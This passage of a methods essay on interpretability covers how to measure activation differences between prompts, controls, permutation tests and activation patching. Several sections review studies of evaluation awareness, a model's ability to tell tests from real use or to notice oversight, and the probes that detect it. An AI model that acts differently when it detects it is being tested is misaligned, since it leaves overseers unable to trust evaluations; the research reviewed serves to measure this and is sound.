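A few coordinates can also dominate the distance between activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured distances between the activations of random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates. At layer 9, distances computed without the three highest-variance coordinates accounted for 0.2 per cent of the variation in the full distances. At layer 11 they accounted for 97 per cent, so a check at one layer is poor evidence about another.

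The measured change also depends on which tokens are compared. If two prompts share a starting token, its activations are identical and add nothing to the difference. But if an edit to a LLaMA2-7B prompt adds an earlier full stop, the massive values should move to the new full stop, and a comparison at the old one would show a drop in the thousands. Token selection may also explain an apparent conflict over Llama 3 8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found no value above about 40 in that model and needed hundreds of directions to explain the variance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.77 per cent of the model's vocabulary produces massive values when placed at the very start. Both findings can be true if *Model Internal Sleuthing* measured words further into the text.

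Comparisons across layers can mislead in the same way. In Qwen3-4B, the massive values appear abruptly at one layer, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, one or two early blocks add them and a few late blocks cancel them. A plot of concentration by layer could therefore jump near the start and fall near the end for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

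Future models may not all have such large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block, which cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 without worsening perplexity. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer did not help, because the massive values formed again inside that channel.

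For existing models, the usual remedy is to standardise: subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation over ordinary text. Of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tried, this worked best at bringing distances between words into line with human judgements of similarity. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. That matters here because a constant mean cancels in a difference vector anyway, so the useful step is the division:

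standardised dᵢ = dᵢ / sᵢ

where sᵢ is the coordinate's standard deviation. The drawback is that division magnifies coordinates that hardly ever vary, including any that contain only noise. Showing the cumulative curve both with and without standardisation is probably the safest course.

### Normalisation rescales everything together

RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector, so a change in one coordinate alters all the others. Suppose a stream has 1,000 coordinates, all equal to 1, and a prompt edit raises one of them to 40. After normalisation, that coordinate is about 24.8 and the other 999 have fallen from 1 to about 0.62. Normalisation therefore raises the number of changed coordinates from 1 to 1,000 and lowers the top-1 share of the squared change from 100 to about 80 per cent.

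Normalisation can also remove a change completely. If an edit doubles every coordinate, the difference vector is as long as the original activation and involves every unit, but the normalised stream is unchanged.

At tokens with massive values, the huge coordinates make up nearly all of the vector's length, so normalisation, which divides by that length, shrinks the rest almost to nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that different tokens with massive values in LLaMA2-7B have nearly identical directions once those values appear, with cosines approaching 1. Two such tokens may differ greatly in their ordinary coordinates before normalisation, but almost none of that difference reaches the next block. Because each block works on the normalised stream, a concentration figure should be labelled as measured before or after normalisation, and ideally both figures should be reported.

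### Dictionaries that are sparse by design

Many researchers avoid the problem of choosing axes by using a learned dictionary of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an activation with a few features from a large dictionary and rebuilds the activation from them. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. If the features stand for concepts, they make better units than arbitrary coordinates.

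But training forces the description to be sparse. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to do this. One penalises the sum of the feature activations, which also makes the active features too small. The other, TopK, keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a TopK dictionary has 15,360 features, a size the team trained for GPT-2 small, and k is 32. At any one token position, at most 64 features can then differ between two prompts, or 0.4 per cent of the dictionary. That limit applies even to two prompts with nothing in common, so a short list of changed features isn't evidence that the change is localised.

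Some methods shorten the list further. One baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracts the average feature activations of two datasets, keeps a chosen number of the largest and smallest differences, and sets the rest to zero. The analyst therefore decides how many features remain.

A feature's effect on the reconstructed activation depends on its activation multiplied by the length of its dictionary vector, so comparing raw activations can rank the features wrongly. The dictionary vectors also aren't perpendicular to one another, so the features' squared contributions don't add up to the total squared change.

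Finally, the dictionary misses part of each activation. If e is the activation minus its rebuilt version, then for prompts A and B:

d = (change in the rebuilt activation) + (e(B) − e(A))

remainder share = ‖e(B) − e(A)‖² / ‖d‖²

The dictionary can rebuild each activation well and still describe the difference between them badly. Suppose both activations have length 100, both errors have length 10 (10 per cent), and the difference between the activations also has length 10, as it might in an early layer. If the two errors are perpendicular, the difference between them has length 14 and the remainder share is 2, so the unexplained part is longer than the change. Errors on similar activations probably overlap, which would make the remainder smaller, but researchers have to measure the remainder and report it alongside the list of features.

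A small remainder may still matter, because its size is a poor guide to its effect. When Olmo and colleagues randomly perturbed an MLP block's output, the effect on the model's prediction error could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on the direction of the perturbation.

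## What should the difference be compared with?

Any edit to a prompt changes several things at once. Replacing "he" with "she" changes a person's gender, but it also changes how common the token is and which words are likely to follow. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment. Changing the gender in a prompt always means changing some words, so the effect of gender is always mixed with the effect of wording. The paper proposes checking whether the effect is larger than harmless rewording would produce. A difference vector needs the same check, because harmless rewording can produce one that is just as long or just as concentrated.

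### Unrelated edits

Suppose prompt B adds "Answer with a lie." to prompt A. An unrelated-edit control might add "Answer with a rhyme." in the same place. This edit has the same number of words and tells the model how to answer, but it has nothing to do with honesty. Any change that both edits produce is not specific to lying.

The control edit should be at the same position in the prompt as the edit being studied, because an earlier edit affects more of the prompt. It should also be the same length, because extra tokens push later ones to new positions and give the attention heads more tokens to attend to.

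It also matters how expected the added text is. The usual measure is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

A token has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024. After a science question, "please" is fairly ordinary and "giraffe" is very odd. An experiment that compares an odd word with an ordinary one partly measures the model's response to oddness. The model under study can supply the surprisals, so control words with similar surprisal are easy to find. The tokens after the edit are also worth checking, because an odd word can make the rest of the prompt less predictable.

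A stricter control keeps the same words but changes their role in the prompt. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) measures how far a cue in the prompt raises the log probability of a target answer. The control prompt contains exactly the same target text but presents it as unrelated, so the presence of that text alone can't explain a gap between the two. The framing around the text still differs, though, so the study doesn't treat the gap as a pure measure of meaning.

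One control edit, such as an instruction to rhyme, is rarely enough because it has effects of its own. With 19 different control edits, a researcher can rank the edit under study among them. If that edit were no different in kind from the controls, it would rank first only one time in 20.

The most basic control is to rerun the same prompts unedited. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 120 harmless, byte-identical prompts. The share of requests that a model complied with differed between runs by 0.0014 on average and by at most 0.0083, which is one answer in 120. This variation comes from the procedure itself, so a difference has to exceed it before it can be attributed to an edit.

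### Paraphrases of both prompts

Paraphrases show how much the activations move when the meaning stays the same. Both prompts need them, because a researcher who rewords only B cannot tell whether the wording of A was unusual.

Let a and a′ be the activations for two different rewordings of A, and b and b′ those for two rewordings of B. Then:

excess = mean ‖b − a‖² − ½ × (mean ‖a − a′‖² + mean ‖b − b′‖²)

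The excess is the typical squared distance between prompts A and B, minus the average of the typical squared distances between rewordings of the same prompt. For example, if the squared distance is 10 between the prompts, 6 within A and 8 within B, the excess is 10 − 7 = 3, and wording accounts for 70 per cent of the apparent difference. With many rewordings, the excess equals the squared distance between the average activation for A and the average for B.

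Even a paraphrase that looks neutral can substantially change how a model performs. Nayan and colleagues reworded 400 questions that test whether a model can tell if its developers are overseeing it. In the mildest condition, another model chose the best of three neutral paraphrases. Accuracy still fell significantly in 13 of 36 models, and the direction of the effect differed between models.

Paraphrasing, like averaging over pairs, can't remove anything that all rewordings of one prompt share, such as the word "test" in every version of B.

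### Subtracting the control

The difference-in-differences formula subtracts the change caused by the unrelated edit from the change caused by the edit under study:

specific change = (y(B) − y(A)) − (y(B′) − y(A′))

Here y is any measurement, such as the activation of one unit. A and B are the prompts before and after the edit being studied, and A′ and B′ are the prompts before and after an unrelated edit. Suppose an instruction to lie raises a unit's activation from 2.0 to 5.0, while an instruction to rhyme, added to another prompt, raises it from 2.2 to 4.6. The specific change is (5.0 − 2.0) − (4.6 − 2.2) = 0.6, so four fifths of the original change would have happened with an unrelated instruction too. If both edits start from the same prompt, y(A) and y(A′) cancel, leaving y(B) − y(B′).

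The subtraction works only if the general effect of an edit is equally large in both pairs and adds to the specific effect. That is doubtful if one edit is much more surprising than the other, which is another reason to match the edits.

The result of comparing two difference vectors depends on whether they are subtracted before or after taking their lengths. Suppose one edit changes two coordinates by (3, 0) and the other changes them by (0, 3). Both changes have length 3, so subtracting the lengths gives 0, as if the edits did the same thing. Subtracting the vectors first gives (3, −3), which has a length of about 4.2. The squared cosine between the two vectors gives the share of one edit's squared length that lies along the direction of the other, which is 0 in this example.

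*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) applies the formula to refusals. It compares the gap between Chinese and US models on political prompts with their gap on non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The estimate was 18.4 percentage points, but reassigning the country labels in all 70 ways of splitting the eight models into two groups of four gave p = 0.243. Leaving out the two most permissive US models changed the estimate to −0.9 points. The claim was about models, so the relevant sample size was eight, although the analysis contained 924 observations. Similarly, 500 prompts written from four templates give a sample of only four templates.

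### Separating context from format

Some properties nearly always occur with a particular surface format, so their effects are hard to separate. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, has this problem. Test questions tend to have lettered options and a rigid layout, while real users write loosely, so a classifier that separates the two sets of activations may be detecting only the layout.

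The solution is a two-by-two design that crosses context with format. Let y be a feature's activation. The effect of context, with format held fixed, is then:

context effect = ½ × [(y(test, rigid) − y(use, rigid)) + (y(test, loose) − y(use, loose))]

Suppose the four values, in the order of the formula, are 4.5, 4.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Rigid tests differ from loose chats by 3.5, but only 0.5 of that comes from context, and the other 3.0 comes from format. Subtracting the second bracket from the first, instead of averaging them, gives the difference-in-differences again. It measures how much more context matters in one format than in the other, and here it is 0.

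*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied this design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper trained two probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read activations. It trained the standard probe on only rigid tests and loose chats, and the paired probe on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test, using activations from layer 24.

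| Context and format | Source of the prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, rigid | Questions from three benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, loose | First turns of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Use, loose | First messages of ShareGPT chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Use, rigid | ShareGPT messages rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly tracked the format. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups it was trained on. Formality doesn't explain it either, because when she rewrote the chats in an academic tone without adding a template, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. An early version of the rigid rewrites understated the effect because some contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in by accident. Removing these raised the error from between 55 and 70 per cent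 to about 94 per cent.

Devbunova's conclusion that the paired probe succeeded by learning the context is less convincing, because both groups of ordinary use come from ShareGPT and neither group of tests does. The probe could therefore have succeeded by recognising ShareGPT content, and scoring it on held-out prompts from the same four groups does not rule this out. The 100 per cent for MuTual is also suspicious, because the opening turn of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation.

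Nayan and colleagues asked open models to classify the same four groups of prompts. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. The best of 32 runs reached 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491 on these prompts, compared with 0.644 on an ordinary set of chat transcripts. This model's answers separate the groups no better than chance, even though a probe on its activations separates them almost perfectly.

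Using a new source for the final test would address the ShareGPT problem. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) does this with a larger grid of prompts that vary by the function they specify and the language they use. Every prompt ends with the same text at the same token positions. Subtracting the activations for two functions in the same language cancels the language's contribution, provided that the contributions of function and language simply add. The study then averages this difference over several languages and tests the average on a held-out language.

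A different approach is to keep the prompts in each pair as similar as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs that share a task and match in style, length and topic. None of the pairs comes from the four test datasets. But the test version of a prompt can mention a benchmark, so the direction may partly represent the words "benchmark" and "test".

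Confusing format with context also affects claims about model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to decide whether a text was a test and explain why, then used a judge model to sort the explanations. For Gemma 3 1B, 96 per cent of the explanations cited formatting or artificial-looking details. For Phi-3 Medium, 60 per cent did, and another 37 per cent cited a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt.

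Singh and Chaudhary also used integrated gradients, which estimates each token's contribution by adding up gradients on a path from an empty input to the real one. The top 5 per cent of tokens supplied about 70 per cent of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 per cent in Phi-3 Medium. They conclude that larger models move from spotting format to understanding context. The models' stated reasons fit this conclusion, though the paper acknowledges that they may not reflect the computation. The attribution result is weaker support, since many small formatting cues would also spread the signal over many tokens. The prompt pairs also change format and context together. For example, one ordinary prompt describes a tutoring app and asks for the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards, while its test version starts with "Task:" and offers four lettered answers. The internal directions were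 also unreliable in Phi-3 Medium, where their AUROC ranged from 0.73 at one layer to 0.22 at others, which means that at those layers the direction ranked the prompts the wrong way round.

### Permuting the labels within pairs

Even with well-designed prompts, an average difference can arise by chance, especially when there are few pairs. A permutation test estimates how often this happens. If the labels A and B meant nothing, swapping them within a pair would not change the distribution of the differences. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of that pair's difference vector d, so the researcher flips the sign of d for a random selection of pairs, recomputes the length of the mean difference vector, and repeats this many times.

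*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical testing in this field, gives a p-value formula that works for this test and several others:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of reruns. If 12 of 999 sign-flipped reruns produce a mean vector at least as long as the real one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Adding 1 to both parts keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any R. It also means that p can't go below 1/(R + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 reruns and 0.0099 for 100.

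The number of pairs also limits how small an exact p-value can be. Five pairs allow only 32 patterns of signs. Flipping all five signs leaves the length unchanged, so at least two patterns match the real result and the p-value can't be below 2/32, or 0.0625.

The shuffling should follow the structure of the data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tests whether sentences are easier for language models when the training data contained more copies of them. Books differ in style and period as well as in how often they were copied, so the study subtracts each book's average from its values and shuffles them 5,000 times within the book. Values from prompts written from several templates should be centred and shuffled within each template in the same way.

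A small p-value rules out chance agreement between the pairs, but an unwanted difference that all the pairs share, such as length, could also make the result highly significant.

### Many units and circular selection

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions using a standard analysis. They had tested so many small regions that some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake using BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation at each layer correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

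The units of a language model offer plenty of chances for such errors. At a threshold of 0.05, a model with 1,188 components would yield about 59 false positives if the prompts had no effect, and one with 350,208 neurons would yield about 17,500. Three corrections are common:

- Bonferroni divides the threshold by the number of units. For 1,188 components this gives 0.000042, which a permutation test can reach only with at least 23,759 reruns.
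- The maximum method records the largest change in any unit on each rerun and compares every real change with those maxima. It requires no more reruns than a test of a single unit.
- Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the units reported. It is less strict, and suits a search for candidates that later experiments will test.

Nayan and colleagues applied the last of these to 140 combinations of model and prompt framing, and 21 remained significant. Without a correction, about seven would have been significant by chance even if framing had no effect.

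Choosing units because they changed a lot, then reporting how much they changed on the same data, is circular. It exaggerates the effect, and correcting p-values doesn't fix this. Suppose 1,000 units change at random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ten that increase most will have an average increase of about 2.7. If we measure the same ten on new prompts, their average change should be about 0.

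The remedy is to choose components on one half of the data and test them on the other. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies attention heads that handle repeated names, screens the heads, ranks them on a separate set of prompts and freezes the selection. It divides the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups that share neither names nor templates. One group supplies an average output to replace each head's own, and the other is used to measure the effect of the replacement. This is stricter than dividing the prompts at random, which would leave nearly identical sentences on both sides.

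### Rerunning the analysis on a randomised network

A network with random weights still has attention, so changing one token changes later activations even though the network has learned nothing. Rerunning the whole analysis on such a network shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the input alone. The formula for p is the same, with a new randomised network for each rerun.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. A probe on any layer of trained BERT could predict the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task used Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the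 variation. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the final layers of the trained model explained more than that.

These results are consistent with trained BERT having information about sentiment. Much of that information is already in the words, and a probe can still find it after a model with random weights has processed them. The comparison isolates what the learned weights add.

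Several nulls are possible, and each addresses a different alternative explanation:

| Null | What a result above it rules out |
|---|---|
| Randomise all weights | The input and architecture alone produce the result |
| Keep the embeddings and randomise the layers | The embeddings already contain the result |
| Randomise one block | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Rotate the activations randomly | Any set of axes would show the same concentration |
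| Shuffle the labels | The method finds a pattern in arbitrary labels |
| Use a partly trained checkpoint | The result was already there at that stage of training |

The random rotation helps check claims that a change lies in a few coordinates of the residual stream. It can't test whether a linear probe can find something, because an ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation.

Beating a randomised network is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says. When two prompts are compared, passing this test shows that training shaped the change. An unrelated edit, such as asking for a rhyme, would also pass, so this test can't replace a comparison with an unrelated edit.

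### What one added word does

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) included an unrelated edit in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, a study of rude prompts. They took 300 questions each from ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (academic subjects) and added one word to the end of each question. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or toxic at one of three levels, as scored automatically.

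The analysis of internal changes covered Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. It used features from transcoders as the nodes of an attribution graph. Each node has an activation and an estimate of how strongly the feature influenced the answer.

They then divided the nodes into stable and sensitive ones. For each question, they built a graph for every kind of added word and normalised the activations within each graph. They calculated how much each node's activation varied between the graphs. Nodes in the lowest quarter by variance became "core" nodes, which the paper interprets as stable reasoning. Those in the highest quarter became "variant" nodes. The variant nodes changed as follows on ARC-Easy, where Cohen's d is the average change in activation divided by its standard deviation:

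| Added word | Activation | Change | Cohen's d | Influence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | | | 0.856 | |
| Polite | 0.106 | +107.8% | 0.069 | 0.999 | +16.7% |
| Random | 0.130 | +154.9% | 0.092 | 1.324 | +54.7% |
| Slightly toxic | 0.109 | +113.7% | 0.061 | 1.037 | +21.1% |
| Moderately toxic | 0.125 | +145.1% | 0.107 | 1.088 | +27.1% |
| Highly toxic | 0.134 | +162.8% | 0.104 | 1.458 | +70.3% |

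Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that added words, particularly toxic ones, redirect computation from stable reasoning towards context-sensitive features. The activation results give little support for singling out toxic words. Highly toxic words raised variant activation by 0.083 and random words raised it by 0.079, so the difference-in-differences is 0.004, about 5 per cent of the rise. For influence, the difference-in-differences is 0.134, or 22 per cent of the rise. The paper's t-tests compare each kind of added word with no added word, so they don't test whether toxic words differ from random ones.

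The percentages also make the changes look bigger than they are. Variant nodes start close to zero, so a small rise more than doubles their activation. By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 counts as small, and these changes all have a d of about half that or less.

The other two sets of questions don't strengthen the case. On GSM8K, random words raised variant activation by 371.0 per cent and highly toxic words by 361.3 per cent. On MMLU, the figures were 148.9 and 153.2 per cent. Influence on MMLU fell by 19.0 per cent with random words and rose by 12.4 per cent with highly toxic ones, but neither change was significant.

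Selecting nodes by variance also guarantees part of the activation result. For example, 500 features might each respond to only one of the five kinds of added word, with 100 features for each kind and an activation of 1 when they respond. All 500 would vary, so all would become variant nodes. Their average activation would be 0 for the original question and 0.2 with any kind of added word, even if the added words didn't affect the model's reasoning. The real graphs contain features like this. The most active feature for "please" responded to polite words, and the one for "banana" responded to "banana" and "monkey".

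Shimgekar and colleagues compared core and variant nodes with randomly chosen ones. Activation changed by an average of 41 per cent in core nodes, 122 per cent in random nodes and 202 per cent in variant nodes, but choosing nodes by variance more or less guarantees that order. Influence changed in the same order, by 40, 45 and 49 per cent. This is better evidence because influence played no part in the selection, but the gaps are small and variant nodes changed less than core nodes on MMLU. Influence also isn't fully independent of activation, since an inactive feature can't influence the answer in such a graph.

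The best evidence for an effect specific to toxicity is a regression interaction that measures whether activation and influence rise faster with the toxicity score in variant nodes than in core nodes. They did on all three sets of questions. The interaction coefficients for activation were 0.367 on ARC-Easy, 0.011 on GSM8K and 0.030 on MMLU, and those for influence were 0.310, 0.158 and 0.042. All six were significant at the 0.001 level. A general response to any added word wouldn't easily produce this pattern, because random words have low toxicity scores but strong effects.

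But the specific part may only be recognition of swear words. The top features for highly toxic prompts responded to profanity, with activations between 10.1 and 12.6, while those for slightly toxic prompts reached only 2.9 to 5.9. The selection probably also favours such features, because three of the five kinds of added word are toxic, so a feature that responds to all insults varies more between graphs than one that responds only to polite words. Choosing the variant nodes with half the words and questions, then measuring them with the other half, would show how much of the interaction remains.

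The effect on accuracy was no more specific. Averaged over the three sets of questions, random words reduced accuracy more than highly toxic words in six of the seven models tested. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, random words reduced accuracy by 25 per cent of its original value and highly toxic words by 15 per cent. The models had to answer with a single token in these tests, and when they could write freely, the effects shrank and most were no longer significant. Random words are likely to be more surprising than polite ones at the end of a question, so surprisal may explain some of the differences between the groups.

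### Specific content in unrelated text

A change that appears on unrelated text can still carry specific content. The clearest demonstration compares two models instead of two prompts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the samples at each of the first five token positions.

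These differences reflected the subject of the fine-tuning and were unrelated to the web text. To translate them into words, the team inserted them into another prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the subject, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. For the cake model, the relevant tokens included "Culinary". Steering with the differences also made the models write text that resembled their training data.

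An AI agent that had access to these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of the 33 models. An agent without the results identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

The shift also affected the models' predictions. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This raised prediction error on the fine-tuning data, while the same replacement along differences between randomly chosen activations, used as a control, had almost no effect. In two of three models, replacing the part along the average difference reduced the error on ordinary text. The team interprets the shift as a form of overfitting, because every training document was about the same subject and it helped the model to represent that subject all the time. Adding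 ordinary text to the training data mostly removed the trace, although some models then learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

The shift would have looked general if the only control had been a change of text. The evidence that it was specific comes from comparing models, since training on cakes and training on financial advice produced shifts associated with different words. A constant offset between two prompts needs a similar control. If a system prompt tells the model to act as a pastry chef, only a comparison with another system prompt of similar length could show whether the resulting offset has anything to do with pastry.

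## Which part of the difference changes the output?

An unrelated prompt edit helps test whether an activation change is specific, but only an intervention such as patching can show whether the change affects the output. Patching units one at a time ranks them by their effect on the output, but showing whether a few units are enough to produce the whole effect requires patching progressively larger groups.

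### The recovery curve

The test has five steps:

1. Rank the units on one set of prompt pairs by patching each unit from B into A and measuring recovery.
2. On a second set of pairs, patch the top k units together from B into A and measure recovery again.
3. Repeat this for larger values of k and plot recovery against k.
4. Repeat it with random sets of units that match the top k in number, type and layer.
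5. Reverse the selection by keeping the top k at their A activations and giving every other unit its B activation.

Using new pairs in step 2 avoids circular selection. In step 4, the random units should ideally also match the top k in how much their activations differ between A and B, because patching a unit that hardly changed has little effect.

The two readings predict different curves. In this invented example, a model has 300 units whose effects simply add up:

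| Units patched | Localised change | General shift | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the change is localised, the curve rises steeply and then flattens. If it is a general shift, the curve rises slowly and stays close to the curve for random sets. The researcher can also test specificity by patching the same units with their activations from a control with an unrelated edit.

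Step 5 helps to interpret the curve:

| Recovery from the top k | Recovery from everything else | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The effect runs through the top k |
| Low | High | The effect is spread out, or the ranking missed the important units |
| High | High | Either group is enough, or the other units already hold the results of the top k |
| Low | Low | The two groups need each other |

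The third row is ambiguous because a stored activation includes the effects of earlier units. Suppose a head in layer 5 detects a repeated name and a head in layer 9 uses that information to determine the answer. Patching in the layer 9 head's activation from B also carries over the effect of the layer 5 head, even if the layer 5 head itself stays at its A activation. High recovery from "everything else" doesn't prove that the top k are unnecessary. A better check is to run B, set only the top k to their A activations and let all later units recompute. If the effect disappears, it depended on those units in B.

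### Between one and twelve heads

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran a test close to this one in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, one prompt containing 50 Bs and 150 Cs and another with the counts reversed. In both, they asked the model to answer "various" or "successful". Neither answer is correct, but reversing the counts changed the difference between their logits, and the team looked for the heads responsible for that change.

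They ranked the heads by how much each one's output directly favoured one answer, then built up a set one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already chosen. They measured the effect of removal by setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero, and measured recovery by replacing those outputs with averages from the other count, in both directions. The recovery score penalises overshooting, so a patch that moves the output by 1.3 times the gap scores 0.7.

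| Order of the symbols | Gap in logits | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery | Removal, random heads | Recovery, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Random | 3.184 | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 | 0.061 |

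The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen sets, and their recovery scores cover only one direction. The gap between chosen and random heads is large in every row, so the effect is fairly concentrated. It is less concentrated when all the Cs come first, because 12 heads then leave about a third of the effect in place.

For three of the four orders, each count allows only one sequence, so the test prompts were the same as the selection prompts. The heads' effects did generalise to other pairs of counts, such as 25 against 175. Averaged over three new pairs, removal was between 0.61 and 0.84 and recovery between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the order.

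Real recovery curves can also go down. In a separate set of runs, 17 to 31 per cent of the additions that Li and colleagues tested lowered the combined score for removal and recovery. Reporting only the best value of k would hide this, so it's better to show the whole curve.

### Adding a unit's change and removing it

A patch from B into A adds one unit's change to a run that otherwise lacks it. A patch from A into B removes that unit's change from a run that otherwise has all of it. For an output y, such as a logit difference, and a unit u:

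adding = y(A, with u from B) − y(A)

removing = y(B) − y(B, with u from A)

Researchers often call these denoising and noising, and they can give opposite answers. Suppose y is 0 under A and 6 under B, and the effect needs both of two heads. Adding either head's change to A leaves y at 0, while removing either head's change from B lowers y to 0. If either head is enough on its own, adding one change to A raises y to 6, and removing one from B leaves y at 6. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first case as AND and the second as OR.

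Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analyse the disagreement in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The difference between the two measurements is an interaction:

interaction = removing − adding

This is another difference-in-differences. It measures how much more the unit's change affects the output when the rest of the network is in its B state than in its A state.

The team measured this for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary, John and the milk. Prompt B repeated one name, while prompt A had no repeated names. The output was the logit difference, meaning the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the correct name towards the output. Adding its change to A raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head, but removing it from B lowered the difference by only 0.294,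 which ranked twelfth. The interaction was therefore −2.281.

Nine other heads, which detect the repeated name and pass on its position, showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 for removing their changes, but only one did for adding them. Adding their changes to A had little effect because A has no repeated name for the later heads to act on.

A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss one of the two groups. Measuring both directions avoids this and takes four numbers per unit: the outputs of A, B and the two patched runs. Li and colleagues averaged the two directions when choosing heads, but also reported them separately because an average can hide a weak effect in one direction.

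### Choosing prompts that interact less

The size of the interaction has an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the unit) × (change in the rest) × (curvature)

The "rest" is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the unit, and the curvature is how far the later computation is from linear. If the prompts are very similar, both changes are small and the two directions should agree.

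The results for GPT-2 small mostly fit this. When the edit changed one word from singular to plural, the heads ranked almost identically in the two directions, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For sentences with names, the correlation was 0.919 when the edit swapped the two names and 0.509 when it removed the repetition. In GPT-2 medium, removing the repetition gave a correlation of only 0.15.

Similar prompts can hide part of the circuit, though. As in the milk example, an edit that only swaps the names hides the heads that detect a repeated name. All four induction heads, which belong to that group, then drop out of the top 26 for removing, whereas one of them ranks second with the other edit. Agreement between the two directions shows that interactions are small for that pair of prompts, but the ranking can still leave out much of the circuit.

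Units also interact, so a set's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's heads would take 10,296 joint patches, and testing every possible set is infeasible. Building up a set greedily, as Li and colleagues did, is a workable compromise. When all the Cs came first, the 12 heads they found this way had a combined removal and recovery score of 1.414, compared with 1.285 for 12 heads chosen by their individual recovery.

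### Pathways that compensate

An attention head may do nothing in a normal run but take over when another head fails. Removing the main head then barely changes the output, and removing only the backup doesn't change it at all, so patching one head at a time can make both look unimportant. To avoid this, researchers can remove a whole group of heads with the same function and then measure the others again.

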